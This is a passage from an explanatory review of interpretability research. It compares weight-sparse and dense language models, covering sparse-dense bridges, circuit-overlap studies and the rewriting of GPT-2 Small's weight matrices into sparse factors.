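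So a dense model can respond to a concept found in its sparse partner. This doesn't show that a sparse model trained alone would have learned the same concept, because training pushed the partner to agree with the dense model. The bracket mistake is better evidence on that point, because similarly capable dense models with no bridge to the sparse one also failed on long nested lists, which suggests that they average over the text too. Sparse and dense models also have trouble predicting the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models with different random seeds do. This is weaker evidence, because a rare name is hard for any model to predict.

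Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits from dense and 75-percent-sparse models that choose steps in simple proofs. The circuits' connections overlapped little, sometimes at close to chance levels. The overlap between sets of attention heads looked high, but fell sharply when they broke ties between equally important heads at random. The models could still share concepts, because these comparisons concern where a computation happens and two models can use the same concept in different places. But the results do rule out treating a sparse circuit as a map of the connections in its dense counterpart.

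The evidence therefore suggests that sparse and dense models share concepts for a few simple features of code, but it is unclear how many of a sparse model's other concepts a dense model also uses. Nobody has matched a large sample of channels between separately trained sparse and dense models the way Wang and colleagues matched features between Pythia and Mamba.

### Whether deployed models have to change

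With a bridge, a company could keep running its dense model and use the sparse one only for inspection. This is the only realistic version of OpenAI's method for the most capable models, since Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models ever to reach that level. But a sparse model that explained everything the dense model does would have to be about as capable, which would make it far too expensive. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model on a narrow set of texts instead, such as examples of deception or refusal. It could help a safety researcher who already knows what to look for, but would reveal little about the dense model's behaviour outside those texts.

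Studying the sparse model also cannot reveal any part of the dense activations that the bridge's translators fail to carry over. The training covers only mixtures that switch between the two models once. A four-layer model has eight places where either model's computation could be used, so there are 256 possible mixtures, and the training uses about 16 of them. Bridges could make it unnecessary to change deployed models, but two successful edits in a four-layer model are far from enough to show that they do.

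A cheaper route is to alter a model that already exists. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes making a trained model's attention sparser, so that fewer heads account for each link in a circuit. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, rewrite an ordinary model's weight matrix W as a product of two sparse ones:

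W ≈ A · B

Suppose that each of 100 outputs is the sum of the same 100 inputs. The matrix W, which connects the inputs directly to the outputs, has 10,000 nonzero weights, but an intermediate unit that adds up the inputs once and passes the total to every output needs only 200 connections. A researcher can then switch off and study intermediate units like this one.

Yan and colleagues rewrote all 48 attention and neuron-layer matrices of GPT-2 Small. Small errors accumulated, giving a loss of 3.90, but adjusting the remaining weights lowered it to 3.44. A model trained from the start with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 but used about 140 times as much text. The two models' circuits were similarly compact on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the sparse-trained model's circuit did little or no damage, while the rewritten model's circuits still worked.

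The comparison gives the new method an advantage that isn't obvious. Only about 68 percent of the sparse-trained model's weights were zero, compared with up to 99.9 percent in OpenAI's models, and it lacked the mild limit on activations that Gao and colleagues had found helpful. The adjusted model is also no longer exactly GPT-2. Yan and colleagues did apply the method to a much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, but replaced only one matrix.

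Ordinary models may also need less changing than researchers assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the neurons of ordinary language models form as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and use those neurons directly to trace circuits. This weakens one argument for changing networks, but a sparse unit can still have several meanings.

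The same caution applies to the rewritten matrices. Yan and colleagues examined six important units in a circuit that compares numbers. Four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two responded to syntax or names. They warn against assuming that every unit has a single meaning or works independently. So far, their method has produced smaller circuits from an existing model with little downside, but there is much less evidence that the parts of those circuits are the model's concepts.
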